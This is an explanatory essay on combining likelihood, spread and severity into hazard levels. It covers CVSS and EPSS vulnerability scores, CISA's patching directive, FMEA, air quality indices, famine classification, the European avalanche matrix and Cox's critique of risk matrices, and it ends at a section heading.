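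The National Hurricane Center considered a surge scale after many people asked for one during a public consultation in 2010, but decided against it. A single surge number for a whole storm would hide local differences, because the height of the water depends heavily on the shape of the coast and seabed, and neighbouring towns can have very different floods. Since 2017 forecasters have instead issued separate storm-surge watches and warnings for individual stretches of the Gulf and Atlantic coasts, so residents can learn that dangerous water is likely nearby whatever the storm's category. Surge has caused a lower share of deaths since 2013, but this is only weak evidence that the warnings work, because they began partway through that period and the earlier period included Katrina.

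### Software flaws: severity without likelihood

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in or cause damage. Security teams cannot fix every vulnerability at once. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had disclosed more than 100,000 that year by mid-November. Many teams rank vulnerabilities by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10.

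The published CVSS score for a security flaw is usually the base score, which describes the flaw, including how hard it is to exploit and how much damage it allows. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". Users can add information about current threats and their own systems, but a score is still complete if they leave those fields at their defaults.

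Attackers use very few of these flaws, though the share depends on what counts as evidence of an attack. The security company VulnCheck confirmed attacks on just 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, according to Bettini (2026), in *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk*. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* gives a total of more than 18,000 flaws under attack in its own monitoring data, which would be nearly 6 per cent of the about 318,000 on record in mid-2026. Both companies sell this kind of data.

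Severe software flaws are somewhat more likely to be attacked. In *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, the consultant Heaton (2026) found evidence of attacks on 626 of 54,012 critical flaws (those scoring 9 or more), or 1.2 per cent. The rate across all 400,837 flaws was about 0.4 per cent, so critical flaws were nearly three times as likely as average to be attacked. But 188 of the 1,733 flaws that attackers had used scored below 7, a common cut-off for urgent repair. Heaton used current scores, which tend to rise after a flaw is published, so more of the 1,733 may have scored below 7 on the day of publication.

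The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) supplies the missing likelihood by giving each flaw a probability, updated daily, that somebody will exploit it within the next 30 days. Severity and likelihood aren't correlated closely enough for one to substitute for the other. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) summarises work by Tan and colleagues, who found no clear correlation between CVSS scores and EPSS probabilities.

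Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested how well EPSS and CVSS pick out the flaws that attackers later use. They took 38,368 vulnerabilities published between March and December 2025, reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5 per cent (1,919 flaws) by each score. Over the following 180 days, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added 40 of the 38,368 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The EPSS list included 16 of these and the CVSS list 5, while a random selection would have caught about 2. Twenty-one were on neither list.

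CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws had the same score. Of its 1,919 places, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, and publication date determined which of the tied flaws were included. Even the best possible tie-break would have raised the number caught only to 9. The result was less clear for flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, when CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3. A different tie-break could have reversed that order.

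One vulnerability in the study shows how quickly likelihood can change. A week after its publication in December 2025, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5 per cent. By day 30 its EPSS probability had reached 63.8 per cent, but the US National Vulnerability Database, the study's preferred source, had rated it 8.8, too low for the CVSS list. CISA added it to the catalogue in March.

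But EPSS can't replace CVSS as the single number. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS doesn't estimate the damage an attack would do or account for an organisation's own defences. It also isn't the probability that attackers will strike any particular organisation. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of exploited flaws never showed up in more than 0.02 per cent of organisations, while fewer than 5 per cent of the flaws reached more than one organisation in ten.

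This difference in spread can reverse a cost-loss decision. Suppose a repair costs a firm $500, a break-in would cost it $200,000, and EPSS gives a 60 per cent chance of exploitation. If attacks reach 0.02 per cent of firms and always succeed, the firm's risk of a break-in is 0.6 × 0.0002, and the repair prevents an average loss of $24, which is less than it costs. If they reach 10 per cent of firms, the repair prevents an average loss of $12,000 and is worth making.

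### Sorting flaws by the response they need

In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set their repair deadlines by four facts about each flaw: whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give total or only partial control. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

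Four facts with two possible answers each give sixteen combinations, which the directive sorts into five responses. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability-management software, gives examples of each:

| Response | A combination that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Repair within 3 days and check for intruders | Known exploitation and total control |
| Repair within 3 days | No known exploitation yet, but an exposed machine, an automatable attack and total control |
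| Repair within 14 days | Known exploitation, partial control, internal machine, no automation |
| Repair within 60 days | No known exploitation, internal machine, automatable attack, partial control |
| Repair at the next major upgrade | None of the four danger signs |

Each level is an instruction, so flaws at the same level are meant to need the same response, at least as far as the four facts can distinguish them. The levels also separate flaws that a severity score would group together. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1 per cent of flaws needed repair within three days and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.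 The deadlines become binding around 7 December 2026.

The directive leaves out how much the affected machine matters. A payroll server and a page showing the canteen menu get the same deadline if the four answers match, although a break-in on the payroll server would do far more harm. An agency that has time to repair only one will have to judge for itself which matters more.

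## Choosing a rule for combining several dimensions

CISA set its repair deadlines with a lookup table, which gives a response for every combination of answers. A lookup table is one of five common rules for combining ratings. The other four are to multiply the ratings, add them with weights, take the highest, or require every rating to reach a threshold.

The choice of rule can matter as much as the ratings. A hazard might be rated 2 for likelihood, 2 for spread and 5 for severity, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Its alert level would be 3 under a rule that averages the ratings, 5 under one that takes the highest, and 2 under one that takes the lowest.

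In the table below, x, y and z are the ratings for likelihood, spread and severity, and a, b and c are weights.

| Rule | Formula | Can a low rating offset a high one? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | x × y × z | Yes, and a zero cancels everything | The order can depend on how the steps are numbered |
| Weighted sum | ax + by + cz | Yes, at a fixed rate | A hazard that cannot happen still scores points |
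| Maximum | max(x, y, z) | No | It ignores every rating except the highest |
| All thresholds required | min(x, y, z) | Yes, the lowest rating sets the level | One low or missing measurement blocks the level |
| Lookup table | One chosen level for each (x, y, z) | Wherever the designers allow it | It needs many separate judgements, which may conflict |

### Multiplying ratings

Multiplication is the right rule for actual probabilities and losses, as in an expected loss, but not for ordinal ratings. If assessors use a scale from 1 to 5 and rate one hazard 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and another 3 for both, the products are 10 and 9, so the first hazard ranks higher. The five steps could instead be labelled 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, which by Stevens's test is just as good because the order is the same. The first hazard's ratings would then be 2 and 6, with a product of 12, and the second's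 would be 4 and 4, with a product of 16. The ranking reverses, although only the labels have changed. Adding the ratings doesn't solve the problem, since the sums change from 7 and 6 to a tie at 8.

When scales have regular steps, the size of the steps determines the right rule. If each step stands for a tenfold increase, a rating of r represents a quantity proportional to 10ʳ, so multiplying two quantities means adding their ratings (10ˣ × 10ᶻ = 10ˣ⁺ᶻ). Hazards rated (1, 5) and (3, 3) therefore have the same expected loss, but multiplying their ratings gives 5 and 9. Multiplying ratings favours hazards with middling ratings over those with one extreme rating, which are often the ones a safety team most needs to notice.

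Engineers combined ratings by multiplying them for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a part or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection, where 10 means that tests are least likely to catch the fault. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number. A potentially fatal fault rated (10, 2, 2) scores 40 and a fault rated (4, 4, 4) scores 64, so a team working down the list would reach the potentially fatal one second. If each one-point step on all three scales multiplied the underlying quantity by the same factor, the ratings should be added instead, and the potentially fatal fault would rank first, with 14 against 12.

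Equal scores for very different faults are just as much of a problem. Quality Digest (2020) compares faults rated (10, 8, 3) and (3, 8, 10), which both score 240. Inspectors will catch nearly all examples of the first, but any that escape could kill a customer. They will miss most examples of the second, but these are only a minor annoyance. AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German motor-industry bodies behind the method, gave a score of 80 as an example of the same problem in slides introducing a replacement. Twenty-one different combinations of ratings produce that score.

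The industry already knew about the weakness. AIAG (2008) had suggested that teams not use the risk priority number as their main measure of risk, and under the older approach any fault with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its risk priority number. In June 2019 AIAG (2019) announced a joint handbook with the German association VDA. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) lists the replacement of the risk priority number by an "action priority" among the changes. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for the same kind of analysis, also introduced the new method.

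The action priority comes from a lookup table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The team must either find an improvement or justify the existing controls if the priority is high, should do so if it is medium, and may do so if it is low.

| Severity, occurrence, detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 3 | 240 | High |
| 3, 8, 10 | 240 | Medium |
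| 10, 6, 2 | 120 | High |
| 2, 6, 10 | 120 | Low |
| 4, 4, 4 | 64 | Low |
| 10, 2, 2 | 40 | Low |

The new table separates the tied faults sensibly. Its treatment of the fault rated (10, 2, 2) is less reassuring, because that fault rises only to the same level as (4, 4, 4). A team that followed the old exception for severe faults would have had to examine it, but under the new table a rare cause and good tests can offset the highest possible severity. That may be reasonable, since a team can't redesign everything that could conceivably kill someone, but it depends on the occurrence and detection ratings being right.

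### Adding with weights

A campsite owner rates each hazard from 0 to 10 for likelihood, spread and severity. She weights the ratings 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, because most complaints she receives are about things that happen often.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Spread | Severity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasps | 10 | 8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Tsunami | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Faulty gas heater in one cabin | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |

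The campsite is 300 miles from the sea, so the tsunami's likelihood rating is zero. Multiplying the ratings would have given it a score of zero, but adding them still counts its other ratings, and no choice of positive weights would bring the sum down to zero. The gas heater's low score is a different problem, which the owner could partly fix by giving severity more weight.

A weighted sum works when each term is a separate harm and all the terms are in the same unit. A household can add the expected cost of burst pipes to that of broken windows, but it can't add the chance of a burst pipe to the cost of one, which is essentially what the campsite owner did. The weights also need a clear meaning, as prices might have in a household budget. The weight "half for likelihood" has no obvious meaning until the owner says how many steps of severity one step of likelihood is worth, and why that rate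 should be the same across the scale.

### Taking the highest rating

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Air Quality Index uses the maximum. The agency converts the concentration of each of several pollutants to an index from 0 to 500, and the overall figure for a place is the highest of these. For each pollutant, published breakpoints divide the concentrations into bands, and the conversion is a straight line within each band:

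I = I_low + (I_high − I_low) × (C − C_low) / (C_high − C_low),

where C is the measured concentration, C_low and C_high are the ends of its band, and I_low and I_high are the index values at those ends.

Under the breakpoints the agency adopted in 2024, a daily average of 35.5 to 55.4 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre corresponds to an index of 101 to 150. A reading of 45 gives 101 + 49 × 9.5 / 19.9, or about 124. If ozone on the same day averages 0.065 parts per million over eight hours, its index is 84, and the city reports the higher value, 124, which is in the orange band, "unhealthy for sensitive groups".

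Taking the maximum across pollutants prevents a low level of one from hiding a high level of another. Low ozone does not make smoke any easier on someone with asthma. The air quality index also partly meets the same-response test, because its bands have similar meanings for each pollutant and much of the advice is the same, such as cutting down on hard exercise outdoors.

But if ozone on another day reaches 0.077 parts per million, its index is 122 and the city still reports 124, even though people are now breathing two pollutants at unhealthy levels. Canada's Air Quality Health Index instead adds up the estimated increases in the short-term risk of death from nitrogen dioxide, ozone and fine particles. These can be added because all three are in the same unit. But the sum can understate the risk during wildfires, when particles rise sharply while the other two pollutants may stay low. British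 Columbia therefore also calculates an index from particles alone and reports whichever of the two is higher.

The maximum also tends to rise as designers add dimensions, because another rating can raise the level but never lower it, even if that rating is wrong. If each of five ratings has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrongly high, the chance that at least one is wrongly high is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The rule is therefore safest with a few well-measured dimensions. The international nuclear event scale also uses the maximum, though for different criteria.

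### Requiring every threshold

Famine classification works almost in reverse. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that UN agencies, governments and aid organisations share, grades hunger in an area from phase 1 to phase 5, which is famine. According to FEWS NET (2024), the American famine early-warning network, an area is in famine when it meets three criteria:

- At least 20 per cent of the population face an extreme lack of food.
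- At least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease.

UN News' *What is famine?* quotes Arif Husain, the World Food Programme's chief economist, as saying there is a famine when the three conditions "come together in a specific geographic area", which may be a village or a whole country. The rule therefore measures spread only as a share of the local population. A famine in one town and a famine across a country are both phase 5, though they need very different amounts of food.

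The criteria for declaring a famine are strict because the word has great political force and a false declaration would damage trust in the next one. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) lists only four famine classifications up to October 2024: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024.

A rule that requires every measure to reach its threshold can put similarly severe crises at different levels. In one invented town, 20 per cent of people are starving, 30 per cent of children are malnourished and 2 people in 10,000 die each day. In another, the figures are 60 per cent, 29 per cent and 1.9. Only the first is classified as being in famine, although a relief agency would struggle to justify going there before the second. USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022) puts malnutrition of 15 to 30 per cent and one to two daily deaths per 10,000 in phase 4, "emergency".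 The IPC calls for urgent action from phase 3 upwards, so nobody following the scale should wait for phase 5, but the word "famine" attracts more attention than "emergency".

Deaths are also the slowest of the three criteria to appear and often the hardest to measure. In a town of 100,000 people, the mortality threshold is 20 deaths a day, and at that rate about 1,800 people would die in three months. Counting them requires household surveys, or hospitals and registries that still work, and wars tend to destroy both of these institutions. A rule that requires evidence for all three criteria is therefore most likely to fail where conditions are worst. It misses cases even with moderately good data. If an area is in famine and each criterion has an independent 90 per cent chance of showing up in the data, all three will show up only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

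The IPC handles this by accepting weaker evidence while keeping the same criteria. FEWS NET describes a separate label, "Famine Likely", for areas where data are insufficient for a full classification. In its 2025 determinations, the IPC used the phrase "reasonable evidence" when analysts had clear evidence that an area had crossed two of the thresholds and could reasonably infer that it had crossed the third.

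On 22 August 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. According to UNICEF USA, health workers in the Gaza Strip had identified more than 12,000 acutely malnourished children in July, six times as many as at the start of the year. The systems for recording deaths had largely collapsed, so the analysts inferred that mortality had passed the famine threshold. They also had no recent surveys of children's weight and height, for which the IPC's threshold is 30 per cent, so they used upper-arm circumference, for which it is 15 per cent. Israel's government rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering its standard. The IPC replied that it had used the arm threshold elsewhere and that the threshold was already in its protocols.

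That November the IPC confirmed famine in two Sudanese cities, El Fasher and Kadugli, again on reasonable evidence. In December, after a ceasefire let more food into Gaza, it found that no part of the territory was still in famine. If the IPC had insisted on a direct count of deaths, it would probably have had to leave Gaza at phase 4 throughout. Inferring deaths was the better choice, but it made the level depend on expert judgement when the warring parties had most reason to dispute it.

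### Looking the level up in a table

The European avalanche matrix comes closest to combining likelihood, spread and severity, because forecasters separately rate the weakest snow in an area, how common that snow is, and the largest avalanche they expect.

Very poor snow can slide without anyone touching it. Poor snow usually takes a skier to set it off, and fair snow usually takes explosives. Size 1 avalanches rarely bury anyone, size 2 can kill a person, size 3 can destroy cars, size 4 can destroy trucks and trains, and size 5 can devastate the landscape. These are the main levels for all 45 combinations:

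| Weakest snow | How common | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | Many places | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Very poor | Some | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Very poor | A few | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Poor | Many places | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Poor | Some | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Poor | A few | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fair | Many places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fair | Some | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
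| Fair | A few | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A forecaster uses the matrix in five steps:

1. Identify each avalanche problem, such as fresh snow or slabs packed by the wind, and where and when it exists.
2. Judge how common very poor snow is in that terrain. If there is almost none, move on to poor snow, and then to fair. If even the weakest snow is good, the level is 1.
3. Estimate the largest avalanche to expect.
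4. Read the level from the matching cell.
5. Do the same for the other problems and publish the highest level.

*The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool* (Müller, Techel and Mitterer, 2025) gives an example in which forecasters expect 40 centimetres of new snow and fairly strong north-westerly winds over the next day. Small avalanches of loose snow may start by themselves in many places (stability very poor, frequency many, size 1), which gives level 2. Skiers could also easily set off medium-sized slabs of new snow in many places (poor, many, size 2), which gives level 3. On slopes facing east and south, the wind is building slabs that may release naturally in some places (very poor, some, size 2 or 3, depending on how much snow the wind moves). Both sizes give level 3, but the size 3 cell also shows a 4 in brackets because many forecasters preferred that level. The published level would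 normally be 3, though a forecaster who thought the larger slabs likely could defend a 4.

The last step in the procedure takes the highest level assigned to any single problem. Müller and colleagues recognise that this is a weakness, because two problems that affect the same slopes may together justify a higher level than either would alone.

Low ratings can offset high ones in the matrix, but not at a fixed rate. Going from size 2 to size 3 raises the level from 3 to 4 where very poor snow is present in many places, but leaves it at 3 where such snow is present in only some places. The main levels also pass a basic consistency check, since weaker snow, more places or larger avalanches never lower the level.

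In this system, frequency measures how widespread weak slopes are in the region. It is also part of the likelihood of an accident for a skier who crosses one slope without knowing which ones are weak. Müller and colleagues therefore treat stability and frequency together as the likelihood of an avalanche, and size as its consequence.

#### Who filled in the cells

Müller and colleagues asked avalanche forecasters across Europe to fill in the table independently, because no physical law gives the level for each combination and there were too few data to derive the levels. Counting earlier versions from the working group and two studies of Swiss data, they had 76 responses from 12 countries. They set each cell to the median response.

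The forecasters agreed almost perfectly at the extremes, but only 18 of the 45 cells had a clear majority. On average, 67 per cent of the votes in a cell went to its main level. Answers also varied by country, with Scottish forecasters putting five cells at level 5 and Norwegian and Swiss forecasters only two. The published matrix shows a second level in brackets where forecasters were still split after testing, and EAWS asks forecasters to consider these cells carefully.

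#### How far forecasters agree

Before the current matrix, the danger level depended noticeably on who issued it. Techel, Mitterer and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial consistency and bias in avalanche forecasts*, compared danger levels in neighbouring regions of the Alps on 477 days over four winters. The levels matched about 90 per cent of the time within one forecast centre's area but only about 60 per cent across boundaries between centres. Forecasters' habits don't explain the whole gap, because snow can differ from one valley to the next and the centres divided their areas into regions of very different sizes. But some centres also consistently issued higher or lower levels than their neighbours.

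Forecasters who use the same table can still disagree about what to put into it. In tests during the winter of 2022–23, pairs of Swiss forecasters who independently assessed the same conditions chose the same stability class 59 per cent of the time, the same frequency 63 per cent and the same avalanche size 74 per cent. They agreed on all three in only 30 per cent of comparisons. Müller and colleagues consider unreliable ratings the main obstacle to more consistent levels. Frequency is especially hard to rate, because forecasters can't test every slope and "some" covers a wide range.

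In the second part of the same work, *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*, Techel, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied how 26 warning services used the matrix over its first three winters. For dry snow, the median service chose a level other than the matrix's main one in 4 per cent of cases. The rates in Andorra, Scotland and Switzerland were 36 to 39 per cent, although the Swiss forecasters set their levels without the matrix.

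The low median is weaker evidence for the matrix than it may seem. Many services' software suggests a level once the forecaster enters the three ratings, so a match may show only that the forecaster accepted the suggestion. Techel and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the danger level or its inputs independently, so there is no outside standard for checking the cells.

Two combinations regularly fell between levels. One was poor snow in some places with avalanches up to size 2, for which the matrix gives level 2, with 3 in brackets. Swiss forecasters issued level 3 in 57 per cent of these cases, while three services in Austria and Italy that used finer ratings issued it in 25 per cent. Level 3 was more common when a forecaster's finer rating leaned towards very poor snow or many places, so some of the apparent inconsistency came from recording a continuous judgement in a few classes.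 The other combination, very poor snow in some places with avalanches up to size 3, was split between levels 3 and 4.

Wet snow produced larger differences in the ratings themselves. Wet avalanches usually start naturally, so by definition the snow's stability should be rated "very poor". Bavarian forecasters gave that rating in 92 per cent of cases and those in Piedmont in only 1 per cent. The difference between the two services' stability ratings therefore reflects how they use the terms more than the state of the snow.

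The same-response test also shows a weakness at level 4. In 60 per cent of cases at that level, forecasters expected large avalanches from very poor snow in many places. In another 16 per cent, they rated the snow poor, with large or very large avalanches possible in many places. Forecasters call this second situation "skier-level 4", because people would trigger most of the avalanches and few would start naturally. A skier should avoid steep slopes in both situations, but a road manager would have good reason to close a mountain road in the first and much less in the second. Publishing the three ratings alongside the level, as some services do, would let the road manager tell them apart.

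### Matching the rule to the purpose

Multiplying the dimensions suits an insurer or a transport ministry that has actual probabilities and losses and wants to minimise average cost. If it has only ratings, it should estimate the quantities behind them, even roughly, before multiplying. A weighted sum suits separate harms in a common unit, such as the health effects of several pollutants or the repair bills from several kinds of storm damage.

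Taking the maximum suits warnings where any one dimension is enough reason to act and a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. For example, a beach manager can close the water because of sharks, strong currents or sewage without averaging the three. The warning should name the dimension that set the level, since swimmers might move to the other side of the headland to avoid a current but not to avoid a shark.

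Requiring every threshold to be met suits formal declarations that would do serious damage if they were wrong. An authority that uses this rule should decide in advance what to do when a measurement is missing, and should tie most practical help to lower alert levels so that aid can begin before every threshold is met.

A lookup table is usually the best choice for ordinal ratings on two or three dimensions, because its designers can consider each combination and don't have to assume that the steps between ratings are equal. With more dimensions it becomes unwieldy, and adding a fourth factor with four classes to the avalanche matrix would raise the number of judgements from 45 to 180. Several people should fill in the table independently, and the designers should mark the cells where the answers differ. They should also check that a worse rating never lowers the alert level and compare the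 results with any numerical estimates they have, because even a two-dimensional table can rank hazards in the wrong order.

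## Checking a likelihood-by-severity table for ranking errors

The most common two-dimensional table is the risk matrix. A team divides likelihood and severity into bands, often five each, and numbers them from the lowest up. It colours the cells, typically green for acceptable hazards, yellow for those to watch and reduce if possible, and red for those it must reduce. Many teams also score each cell by multiplying or adding its two band numbers. Assessors then estimate the likelihood and severity of each hazard, find its cell, and start with the hazards that have the most serious colour or the highest score.

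The scores in these tables often have no stated basis. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) reproduces a US Army table in which each cell's score is 0.4 times the likelihood rating plus 0.6 times the severity rating. An unlikely catastrophe (likelihood 2, severity 4) and an almost certain marginal loss (likelihood 5, severity 2) both score 3.2, and Wall found no explanation of why the two should be equal.

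A rank reversal occurs when the hazard with the smaller expected loss gets the higher level. If the bands have numerical limits, anyone can check for reversals with simple arithmetic.

### Auditing a five-by-five table

Suppose likelihood and loss each run from 0 to 1 on a matrix, divided into five equal bands, and a loss of 1 is the worst the organisation could suffer. The team scores each cell by multiplying its two band numbers, as many teams do, even though ordinal ratings don't support multiplication.

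| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 1.0 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.086 |

B gets the higher score, although A's expected loss is more than twice as large.

The whole table can be audited by finding the range of expected losses each cell can hold. The product of a cell's lower limits is the smallest expected loss, and the product of its upper limits is the largest. The cell in row i and column j runs from (i − 1)(j − 1)/25 to ij/25. Its score, ij, is 25 times the largest expected loss in the cell and doesn't reflect the smallest. A's cell runs from 0 to 0.20 and B's from 0.08 to 0.24. A reversal is possible whenever two cells have different scores and their ranges overlap, as these do.

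The lowest bands cause the worst ranking errors because they reach down to zero. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.001 and a loss of 0.9 scores 5, and its expected loss is 0.0009. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.19 and a loss of 0.19 scores only 1, but its expected loss is 0.036, which is 40 times as much.

Newer fields have adopted the same design. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, describes matrices that multiply a likelihood rating by a severity rating, each from 1 to 5. In its example, likelihood runs from below 1 per cent (1) to above 90 per cent (5), and severity runs from mild inconvenience (1) to a death or a loss of more than $10 million (5). A 0.9 per cent chance of a death would therefore get the same score, 5, as a near-certain mild inconvenience.

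### Cox's three conditions

The risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out how far a matrix's colours can agree with expected loss. They can't agree perfectly. Hazards with the same expected loss lie on a falling curve, p × L = constant, whereas the borders between cells are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore set three weaker conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains step by step:

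- **Weak consistency:** every red hazard has a larger expected loss than every green one.
- **Betweenness:** a small rise in both likelihood and severity cannot take a hazard straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** hazards with the same expected loss get the same colour as far as a grid allows. Cox enforces this only for red and green.

The first condition already means a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose that in the five-by-five table the cell with both likelihood and loss from 0.6 to 0.8 is red, and the cell with the same loss range and the next lower likelihood is green. A hazard with a likelihood and a loss of 0.61 is red, with an expected loss of 0.37. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.59 and a loss of 0.79 is green, even though its expected loss is higher, at 0.47. The same error occurs at any edge shared by a red and a green cell, because the curve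 of equal expected loss crosses the edge at a slant.

The bottom row and the leftmost column also cannot contain a red cell. Every cell there includes hazards with an expected loss close to zero, which is lower than the expected loss of some hazards in the green corner cell.

Cox proved that if a matrix meets all three conditions, its bottom row and leftmost column must be entirely green, and the row and column next to them can't contain red. This leaves only one possible colouring for a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours. Krisper (2021) notes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that a five-by-five matrix with equal steps has two. The table below shows the four-by-four colouring, with the range of expected loss in each cell.

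| Likelihood | Loss 0–0.25 | Loss 0.25–0.5 | Loss 0.5–0.75 | Loss 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green, 0–0.25 | Yellow, 0.19–0.50 | Red, 0.38–0.75 | Red, 0.56–1 |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green, 0–0.19 | Yellow, 0.13–0.38 | Red, 0.25–0.56 | Red, 0.38–0.75 |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green, 0–0.13 | Yellow, 0.06–0.25 | Yellow, 0.13–0.38 | Yellow, 0.19–0.50 |
| 0–0.25 | Green, 0–0.06 | Green, 0–0.13 | Green, 0–0.19 | Green, 0–0.25 |

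Every green hazard has an expected loss of at most 0.25, and every red one has at least that. In Cox's scheme, yellow mainly serves to separate green from red. Yellow hazards range from 0.06 to 0.50, so a yellow hazard can have a smaller expected loss than a green one or a larger one than a red one.

The bottom right cell is green even though it includes a 24 per cent chance of the worst possible loss, and most safety managers would want another colour there. They could get it by using narrower bands for low likelihoods, or by rejecting one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the lowest bands reach zero and that expected loss is the right measure of risk, but it assumes nothing about which hazards an organisation faces. Wall rejects the second assumption, arguing that colours are meaningless unless they reflect how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome.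 A household that could not survive a $200,000 loss has good reason to colour that cell red. A colouring that breaks Cox's conditions is therefore not always a mistake, but the team should be able to state the preference behind it.

### How many pairs a matrix can compare

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, "e.g., less than 10%". Unlike the theorem, this fraction depends on how the hazards are distributed. Suppose likelihood and loss are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable. A hazard in the four-by-four table then has a 4/16 chance of being red and a 7/16 chance of being green. The colours alone show for certain which hazard is the greater risk only when one is red and the other green, which happens in 2 × 4/16 × 7/16, or 22 per cent, of pairs. In a two-by-two table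 with one red cell, one green and two yellow, the share is 12.5 per cent.

The percentage therefore varies, and Cox's 10 per cent is one example. The test behind it is also strict, because it counts every yellow–green pair as a failure even though the yellow hazard usually has the larger expected loss. Pairs with the same colour are a more serious problem, because very different risks can get identical ratings. Cox calls this range compression. In the table above, green covers expected losses from zero to 0.25.

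### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

Cox's most serious criticism concerns hazards whose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning the more likely ones tend to do less harm. This is common, partly because organisations work hard to make their worst accidents rare.

In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) describe Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix for hazards whose likelihood always equals a fixed number minus their severity. If that number is 0.75 and both axes are divided at 0.5, the matrix rates a hazard low when both values are below 0.5, high when both are above, and medium otherwise. The low hazards have likelihoods and severities between 0.25 and 0.5, so their expected losses are between 0.125 and 0.141. The medium hazards have expected losses between 0 and 0.125. A manager who deals with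 medium hazards before low ones therefore puts every pair of one medium and one low hazard in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get about half of these pairs right.

Negative correlation alone doesn't guarantee this result. If z is 1.25, the hazards fall into the medium and high cells. The medium ones have expected losses from 0.25 to 0.375 and the high ones from 0.375 to 0.391, so the table ranks every pair correctly, although the correlation is just as strong. An auditor needs to know where the hazards lie on the table as well as how the two ratings are related.

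Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Because the frequencies varied about a millionfold, the researchers used tenfold bands. Frequency and severity had a strong negative rank correlation (−0.81). Even so, the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. The low category was very wide, with expected losses from 0.003 to 3 on the study's scale. The researchers found a reversal only after adding four hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, although their expected losses of 0.21 and 0.50 were well below that of a real virus rated low. The researchers concluded that the problem was real but had limited practical scope in this case, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

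The severities in that study were the researchers' own judgements, on a scale from 10 to 100,000. Multiplying them by the frequencies gives an expected loss of 0.1 for HIV and 90 for Epstein–Barr virus, which the study rated low for severity but which 90 per cent of donors carried. Few people would want a blood service to set its priorities by that ranking, yet the study used it as the standard for judging the matrix.

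### Thirty papers from the oil industry

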